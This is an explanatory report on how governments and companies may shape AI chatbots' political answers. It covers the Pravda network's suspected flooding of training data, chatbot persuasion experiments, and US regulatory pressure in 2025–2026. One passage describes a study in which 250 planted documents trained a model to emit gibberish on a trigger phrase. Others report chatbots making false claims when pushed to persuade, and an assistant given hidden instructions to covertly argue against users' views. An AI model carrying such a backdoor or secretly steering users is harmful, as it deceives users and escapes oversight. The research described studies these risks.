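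Neither study found that a government had asked an American company for these refusals. Chinese rules, by contrast, require Chinese models to give acceptable political answers. India's government has pressured developers publicly. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user in India that critics had called some of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but dropped the demand within two weeks. Google also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about India's election that spring. It had announced such limits for elections in general before the dispute, so this may have been ordinary caution rather than a response to the government, and outsiders could not tell which from the refusals alone.

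### Planting text for models to learn

A government could also publish text for AI models to pick up. In *Good Authority*, Waight and her colleagues say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect future attempts. The Chinese newspaper articles in their study date from 2012 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so they were written for people.

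The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites published millions of articles in 2024 but had few human visitors, so the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that their real audience might be AI systems. This is a reasonable guess about the motive, but so many pages are cheap to produce, and the operators may also have wanted to appear in search results.

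Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard had chosen claims the network was spreading, and some of its prompts asked for the falsehood outright. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that four chatbots repeated such claims in only 5 percent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 percent. This happened mostly on obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered. Chatbots that search the web can also find these pages when a user asks a question, so a false answer does not show that the page was in the training data.

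Planted text can influence a model without filling millions of pages. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents could train a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number hardly depended on the model's size. But the phrase was rare, so no other training text counteracted the planted documents. Changing a model's answers about a famous president is probably much harder, because millions of other pages discuss him. It may be easier with a little-known politician or in a language with few websites.

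It can also be hard to tell who planted the text. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of what chatbots say about Iran in Persian, tried to record who controlled each site they cited. It could not classify 7.3 percent of the citations, most of which led to anonymous, recently registered Persian sites. Some of these may be propaganda made for chatbots, but Iranian dissidents also have good reasons to hide their names.

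### Disclosing government requests

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests about their models' answers, at every stage from training to use, and to explain how they responded. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to tell users when a law, a company rule or government pressure has affected an answer. The Board asks companies to look for and correct speech restrictions that their models have learned by accident.

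Social media companies already publish some figures on government requests. They can also block a post in only the country where it is illegal. But if a company trains a model to avoid criticising the Thai king, the restriction may apply to everyone who uses the model, including people who build other products on it.

Disclosure would help most with direct government demands, provided companies also reported informal ones. It would reveal little about state influence that models inherit from training data, because governments do not have to ask companies for it. Companies would also find it difficult to tell users why a model refused when they do not know the reason.

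The companies have said little in public. The AI companies that the Associated Press asked about the Board's study did not immediately reply, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond when asked about the *Nature* paper (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). When *Fortune* asked about both studies in August, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

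The machine-learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré told Tang that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one government story as thousands of independent sources, and should test their models in many languages. Removing exact copies is not enough, since the makers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates and 3.1 million documents still matched. A company could eliminate the gap between languages in its chatbot's answers by secretly translating every question into English, but Waight and colleagues point out that the state-coordinated text would still be in the training data.

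## Experiments on how far chatbots can change political opinions

A slanted answer from a chatbot matters politically only if it changes what people think or do. Most researchers have studied this by paying people to discuss a political question with a chatbot set up to persuade them, and asking their opinion before and after. In these conversations, chatbots now change opinions more than campaign advertisements or expert debaters do. But when researchers hid a chatbot's purpose and let people use it for everyday tasks over eight weeks, it had very little effect.

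### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published two large studies with some authors in common. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, compared 19 language models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with UK adults. On average, the models moved people's support for a policy by 9.4 percentage points.

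The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares several factors that could make a chatbot more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point. Instructions made a larger difference. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and models told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11.

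Earlier experiments had also found little benefit from personal targeting. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring either.

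A later contest between chatbots and people gives better evidence that the quantity of claims matters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more than that. A chatbot's typical reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made a chatbot write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

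Making more claims persuades more people, possibly because each claim adds a little or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. This would explain why personal information adds so little, since a chatbot that makes 37 claims doesn't have to guess which one will work. A company that wanted to influence its users would not need to know much about them.

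Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several models the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. The instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

### Persuasion and accuracy

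The most persuasive models in the *Science* study also made more false claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The study estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. Across all the chatbots, the average was 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16 percent inaccurate.

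David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". The results support this explanation, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds.

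False claims still do damage because people cannot easily spot them. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

### Conversations about candidates

The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested conversations about elections. In late summer 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans and asked them to rate Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Each participant then chatted for about six minutes with an AI model that supported one of the candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

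Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). Participants in those countries moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. The largest shift came in a test about a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people have firm views.

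These points measure how people feel about a candidate, so a 4-point shift does not mean that 4 percent of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers the other candidate, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may switch. Science News reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims, although all had instructions to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that this reflects imbalances in the models' knowledge.

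### A hidden slant in everyday use

A company that slanted its assistant would probably not tell users. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an early test of undisclosed bias. American Republicans and Democrats gave their opinions on little-known political topics and then discussed them with a model that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Their opinions tended to move towards the model's slant. But the researchers had chosen obscure topics and asked people to discuss them, so the model always had a chance to influence them.

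Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that advantage in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

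| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion of UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on an imagined vote on UBI (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The assistant had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Lack of exposure was not the only reason for the small effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with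 the fewest, but did not change their minds more. Passing remarks in conversations about something else may not be persuasive.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the hidden-persuasion group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations. But even if the open conversation's effect had faded by 60 percent, it would still have been about four times as large as the hidden campaign's.

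Users with the slanted assistant rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not trust it less or use it noticeably less during the experiment, although the payments gave them a reason to stay. A company that slanted its assistant might therefore face only a small penalty, at least until a journalist or researcher exposed it.

A determined owner could also do more than this experiment did. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, not its post-training, and told it to be discreet. But they chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in discussions of work or money. They expect a hidden campaign about a well-known candidate to achieve even less.

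### How long the effects last

Much of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within weeks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Claude that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support for the policy was about 13 points higher right after the conversation but only about 5 points higher a month later. More of the increase lasted on a broader index of three questions. The table compares these results with the other experiments in which researchers contacted people again.

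| Subject of the conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues | Three weeks | About 60% |
| College fees for immigrants | About five weeks | 38–57%, depending on the measure |
| British policy issues, in the *Science* study | One month | 36–42% |
| Candidates, in the *Nature* study | One month | About a third |
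| British policy issues, in the 2026 contest | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the 2026 contest, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The chatbots also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but this effect was gone when the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later.

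A conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election, but one in the last week could keep most of its effect until polling day. A chatbot that people use all year could repeat its arguments, but nobody has yet shown that repetition increases the effect, and the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues found no sign that it does.

### The case against large effects in elections

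The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues divides the persuasion of voters into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. The researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, only 73 wrote at least two messages.

The same researchers estimated that winning a vote by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, while an advertisement would be only 1 percent as effective, the lowest guess among 12 experts the researchers consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14 percent, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7.

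Rival campaigns also respond to each other. If two parties use equally good chatbots to reach similar numbers of voters, most of their effects should cancel out. Vargiu and Nai warn that the experiments did not include the many competing messages voters see in a real campaign. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon compares the fear of AI persuasion with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a company that people credited with using personal data to sway votes in 2016. Later research largely debunked such claims. He expects people to discount claims from chatbots they distrust, as they already do with newspapers and politicians. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will reduce trust in both.

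Researchers have a similar dispute about misinformation in general. In *Nature* in 2024, Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that false stories online mostly reach a small fringe of people who are looking for them. If so, much of the alarm about false stories is exaggerated. But material that contains no plain falsehood can also mislead people. In *Science* the same year, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook posts about Covid vaccines. They estimated that unflagged posts that encouraged doubts reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false, mainly because far more people saw the unflagged posts.

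A chatbot could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, so counting its false statements would underestimate its influence. Some scholars still find the experiments encouraging, because the results show that evidence can change people's minds even about politics. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford shares some of this optimism but warns that if facts are what persuade people, political groups may try to control the institutions that produce them, so that the facts that suit these groups get into the models.

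### What changes when one company owns the assistant

Finding an audience is difficult mainly for campaigns. The owner of a popular assistant already has one, and some of its users ask about politics unprompted. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation, but 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

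These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who discuss the election at least once could be higher. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in the eight weeks before an election. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of being about the election, about a third of such users would bring it up at least once. The real share is probably lower, because people interested in politics are likely to ask about it repeatedly. Velez and colleagues add that such people are usually the hardest to persuade. That may not apply to undecided voters who ask a chatbot how to vote.

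Competition between campaigns also protects voters less from a slanted chatbot than from slanted advertising. A voter who sees one party's advertisement will probably see the other party's too, but a voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates gets one answer and cannot see what it left out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same models, the company that controls the models could decide which positions they will argue for. Rival chatbots, newspapers and friends can still correct a slanted answer, but only if the voter consults them.

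The ability to build a persuasive chatbot is harder to monopolise than access to an audience. In the *Science* study, researchers took a small model that anyone can download and trained it to be at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small party or an extremist group could do the same, but it would still have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

### How large a shift would decide an election

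Suppose that 10 percent of voters discuss an election with a slanted chatbot, and that 3 percent of those voters switch from one of the two leading candidates to the other because of it. Then 0.3 percent of all voters switch (0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003). One candidate gains 0.3 points and the other loses 0.3, so the gap between them changes by 0.6 points. The table shows the change in the gap under other assumptions.

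| Situation | Voters exposed | Share of them who switch | Change in vote share | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign's chatbot | 10% | 3% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Two equally effective rival chatbots | 10% each | 3% each | 0 | 0 |
| One assistant that half of voters ask | 50% | 3% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| The same assistant, if two-thirds of switchers return to their first choice | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points | 1 point |

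The 3 percent figure is an assumption, since none of these experiments measured actual votes. It may be too high for famous candidates, because the conversations in the *Nature* study rarely changed how people planned to vote. Even if half of voters used the same assistant, the larger shift would happen only if they asked it about the election or it raised the subject itself. Velez and colleagues found the latter hard to do without annoying people.

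A chatbot changes the result of a two-candidate election if it shifts the gap between the candidates by more than the lead the winner would otherwise have had. Each voter who switches candidates changes the gap by two votes. In Poland's presidential run-off in June 2025, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by about 1.8 points, so a chatbot that moved 0.3 percent of voters to Trzaskowski would not have changed the result, but one that moved 1.5 percent would have. In Hungary in 2026, Fidesz trailed by more than 14 points. Even if half of all voters had asked the same chatbot, it would have had to win over about 15 percent of them for Fidesz to draw level.

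In a parliamentary election, the result also depends on where the switchers live. A shift of 1.5 points across the country would change the winner only in constituencies where the leading candidate was less than 3 points ahead, but those constituencies could decide who has a majority.

It would be hard to prove afterwards that a chatbot had caused any of this. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily miss a 1.5-point shift, and the election result would not show why people had switched. The chatbot's answers would be better evidence. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders should regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for sudden political changes in the answers, which could reveal a slant before anyone votes.

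## The United States, 2025–2026: government pressure on AI and media companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to dictate what private companies publish, so no American regulator can test AI models for acceptable political answers, as China's regulator does. But the federal government buys software, polices advertising, reviews mergers and controls exports. A company that needs a favourable decision in any of these areas has a reason to please the officials who make it. In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump's administration used all four powers on AI and media companies.

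In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies not to support it, but may not threaten them with legal penalties to suppress it. Americans call such informal pressure jawboning. It is hard to prove, because a threat can be implicit and the company often has its own reasons for doing what the official wanted.

### Rules for the chatbots the government buys

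Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion policies an ideological dogma. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, point out that it also lists particular ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. The order has no matching list of right-wing ideas.

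A vendor can comply largely by disclosing information to the agency, such as the model's hidden instructions or test results. If the agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing it. The three groups accept that the order may well be lawful, since a government can choose what it buys. But developers usually sell the same model to agencies and to the public, so a change made for an agency can also affect the public.

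OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness in the autumn of 2025. The timing suggests the tests may have been a response to the order, but neither company presented them that way. Both also have a commercial reason to be even-handed, because their customers span the political spectrum.

### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to bypass Congress with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the order was meant to override or penalise state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome. Among other things, it told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to explain when state laws that force changes to "truthful" AI answers conflict with federal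 law.

The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. It rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The law firm Steptoe describes the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems give the best answers that current technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy, unless the company tells them otherwise. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time.
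3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without making this clear, is probably deceiving its customers.
4. A state law is no excuse. If it requires such steering, federal law may override it.

Only deliberate design choices count, not ordinary errors. A company can also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, but the notice must be prominent and persistent. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington.

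On its face, the FTC's theory applies to steering in any political direction. Its examples include changes made under political or public pressure, so a developer that quietly made its chatbot more favorable to the administration could be breaking the rule. Elon Musk's company could also have broken it by adjusting Grok. But the ideological goals the FTC names, "equity" and the correction of what a developer believes are "historical injustices", are both associated with the left.

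The FTC's main example of a state law fits its argument poorly. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives". Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its original rules. The new law, passed in May 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. It requires documentation and notices to the people affected, and divides responsibility for discrimination that state law already prohibits. It excludes systems not intended for such decisions, so it would rarely affect a chatbot's answers about a president.

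The FTC approved the proposal 2–0, after Trump had dismissed the agency's two Democratic members in March 2025. The comment period closed on 31 July. The official notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gives no effective date, and by early December the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version.

A final version would not bind anyone either. The law firm BCLP calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools. The three digital-rights groups recall that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast in 2008, but an appeals court threw out the order. To punish a developer, the FTC would have to show in court that the developer had misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

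### The comments for and against

Bilal Sayyed of the think tank TechFreedom offers the most useful partial defence of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it goals materially different from those users would expect. Sayyed thinks parts of the proposal rest on settled law and others depart from it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

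Even the digital-rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company advertises one thing and secretly builds another. They object to the assumption that every AI product has promised accuracy above all. A medical tool, a recruitment system and an educational chatbot have different purposes, and a question may have no single best answer. The groups also argue that developers have no neutral version of a model to restore, because a raw model is not much use before post-training, which always involves choices. This argument is right about tone and emphasis but weaker for plain facts, since a chatbot trained to misstate who won an election would be wrong by any standard.

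Their strongest objection is about who would judge. They imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent warning, on the grounds that readers expect the truth and the editors have an undisclosed ideology. A later administration could use the same power over answers about climate science. They doubt that the current administration would judge fairly, since the White House has called the 2020 election "rigged and stolen" and the federal health agency no longer accepts the evidence that vaccines do not cause autism.

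The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not, so a rule that would be unconstitutional for a chatbot's opinions might be lawful for software that screens job applicants. Civil-rights groups were more concerned about systems like the screening software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of treating any attempt to correct discrimination as ideological bias that makes a system less accurate. Correcting a biased system can make it more accurate, for example if it learned from a company's prejudiced hiring decisions.

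Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, criticizes the proposal for naming no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. The criticism is fair, because the proposal relies on a theory about what consumers believe. But a vague proposal can still influence companies, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win. The FTC concedes that it may be difficult to say exactly where bias begins, which gives a cautious developer a reason to avoid anything the agency might consider biased.

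### The evidence that developers impose hidden bias

The administration's best evidence is Google's Gemini chatbot, which in February 2024 drew Black and Asian people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and often refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature and explained that it had tuned the software to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was obviously wrong. The company had steered the output towards a social goal without telling users. The July 2025 order cites this kind of result, along with a chatbot that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear war.

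In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 AI models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

A developer may not have intended a slant that users can see. The digital-rights groups cite work by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative group of people rating answers in post-training would pass on the prevailing assumptions of their society. Slanted answers also may not change users' opinions, and hidden persuasion by a chatbot had little effect in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Still, the administration is right that a handful of companies make these choices for millions of users and seldom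 explain them. Google changed Gemini within days because users posted the pictures and laughed at them. A subtler slant in written answers might have lasted much longer.

### The complaint against the Biden administration

Republicans had accused the previous administration of jawboning. In 2021, White House officials sent social media companies angry messages about posts that discouraged Covid vaccination. President Joe Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and aides spoke publicly of changing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. A district judge and an appeals court largely agreed that officials had probably gone beyond persuasion.

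In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by six votes to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that the plaintiffs could not sue, because they had not shown that officials' pressure caused the removal of their posts or would probably do so again. The platforms had begun to remove similar posts before the officials complained, and had their own reasons for doing so. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one plaintiff had shown a clear enough connection.

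The complaint has more support than the lawsuit's outcome might suggest. In internal messages that the House Judiciary Committee published in 2023, a Facebook executive asked why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made, and a colleague answered that the administration and others had been pressing it to do more. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2024 that the pressure had been wrong but that the company had made its own decisions. In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the case by agreeing that, for ten years, three health and security agencies would not threaten platforms over the plaintiffs' posts.

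Some of the evidence against Trump's officials is just as direct, although most officials who press a company are less open about it than Attorney General Pam Bondi was in October 2025. She announced on television that the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove an app for reporting the locations of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. Facebook removed a group with a similar purpose. According to Techdirt, a federal court later found that such demands violated the First Amendment.

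### What companies received and what they gave

Business deals that depend on government approval are harder to judge, because a company may make concessions without anyone asking. The table separates what the government granted, what the company gave, and what evidence connects the two.

| Case | What the government granted | What the company gave | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic, 2025 | FTC clearance | A promise not to boycott media over their politics | Written into the FTC's order |
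| Skydance's purchase of Paramount, 2025 | FCC approval | An official to review complaints of bias, and an end to diversity programmes | Written commitments to the FCC |
| The same purchase | FCC approval | $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit | Timing |
| Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, 2026 | No antitrust challenge within the legal waiting period | A reported promise of changes at CNN | Unnamed sources |
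| TikTok's US business, 2025–2026 | Delayed enforcement and approval of the sale | A sale to mostly American investors, and a reported fee | Executive orders for the sale, press reports for the fee |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Renewed permission to offer them | Unspecified safeguards | A letter from the commerce secretary |

Conservatives had long complained that large advertising groups kept advertisements off right-wing sites. The FTC allowed Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the world's largest, to merge on the condition that the new company not do this for political reasons, though individual clients can still choose where to advertise. This is the best-documented exchange in the table. The condition restricts a large company's power over the media's income, and it also let officials use a merger review to obtain something they might not have won in court.

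#### Paramount, CBS and CNN

Paramount owns the television network CBS. In 2024 Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's election. Many lawyers considered the suit weak, but Paramount settled it on 1 July 2025 while waiting for the FCC to approve its sale to Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison. The FCC approved the sale on 24 July. Paramount and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, both denied that the settlement and the approval were connected. The timing is suggestive, but companies also settle weak suits to save money and trouble, and nobody has produced a message in which an official asked Paramount to pay.

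Ellison then made Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist critical of the mainstream media, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025, Weiss withdrew a report on Venezuelans whom the administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador, hours before it was due to air. The reporter called the decision political, while Weiss said the report needed more work, including an effort to interview officials. Many people still saw it because a Canadian broadcaster had already put it online, and CBS broadcast a version in January.

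Ellison then bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, a news channel that Trump had often attacked. Netflix had agreed to buy the company's studios and streaming business. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ellison had promised administration officials sweeping changes at CNN, and Trump said publicly that any deal should include a sale of the channel. Paramount later announced that the waiting period under antitrust law had ended without a challenge. A week after that announcement, in February 2026, Netflix withdrew when Paramount offered more.

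Paramount's higher price explains why the shareholders preferred its bid, but not the reported promise. The report of that promise comes from unnamed sources, however, and Ellison said publicly that CNN would keep its editorial independence. Paramount and Netflix would also have raised different competition problems by merging with Warner, so a regulator who didn't care about news coverage could still have treated the two bids differently. To show that officials favored Paramount in exchange for the promise, an investigator would need records of what they asked for or evidence that they departed from their usual standards.

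#### TikTok

Trump's leverage over TikTok came from a law that Congress passed in April 2024 with votes from both parties. It required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the deadline, although the law allowed only one extension of 90 days. During that year, TikTok depended on Trump's willingness to overlook the law.

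The sale closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 percent of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The venture decides which posts to remove, and was to retrain the feed algorithm on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, supports Trump. He is David Ellison's father and helped finance the Paramount bids. The Ellison family has therefore gained a television network and a stake in one of the most popular video apps among young Americans, and its largest media purchase required the government's consent.

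But Oracle had stored TikTok's American data since 2022, so it was an obvious candidate to invest for reasons other than politics. A 15 percent stake also does not give one investor control of the feed. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the investors would pay the Treasury about $10 billion for the government's role in arranging the deal. The payment is not evidence of a promise about content.

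Days after the sale, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of immigration raids. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, which had disrupted many kinds of video. A user whose video got no views could not have distinguished a technical fault from deliberate suppression. Finding out whether the new owners have changed the feed's political slant would require internal records or an experiment like the one on X.

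### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon ended an agreement with the company because of this refusal, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Pentagon formalised the designation in March, and Anthropic went to court.

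In June a separate dispute began over Anthropic's most capable models. Trump had just signed an order that invited developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order explicitly barred officials from turning the review into a mandatory licence (Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). On 12 June, the Commerce Department banned foreigners, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

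On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Four days later the department lifted the remaining restrictions. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on whether export control law fits, partly because people who use a chatbot over the internet receive its answers, not a copy of the model.

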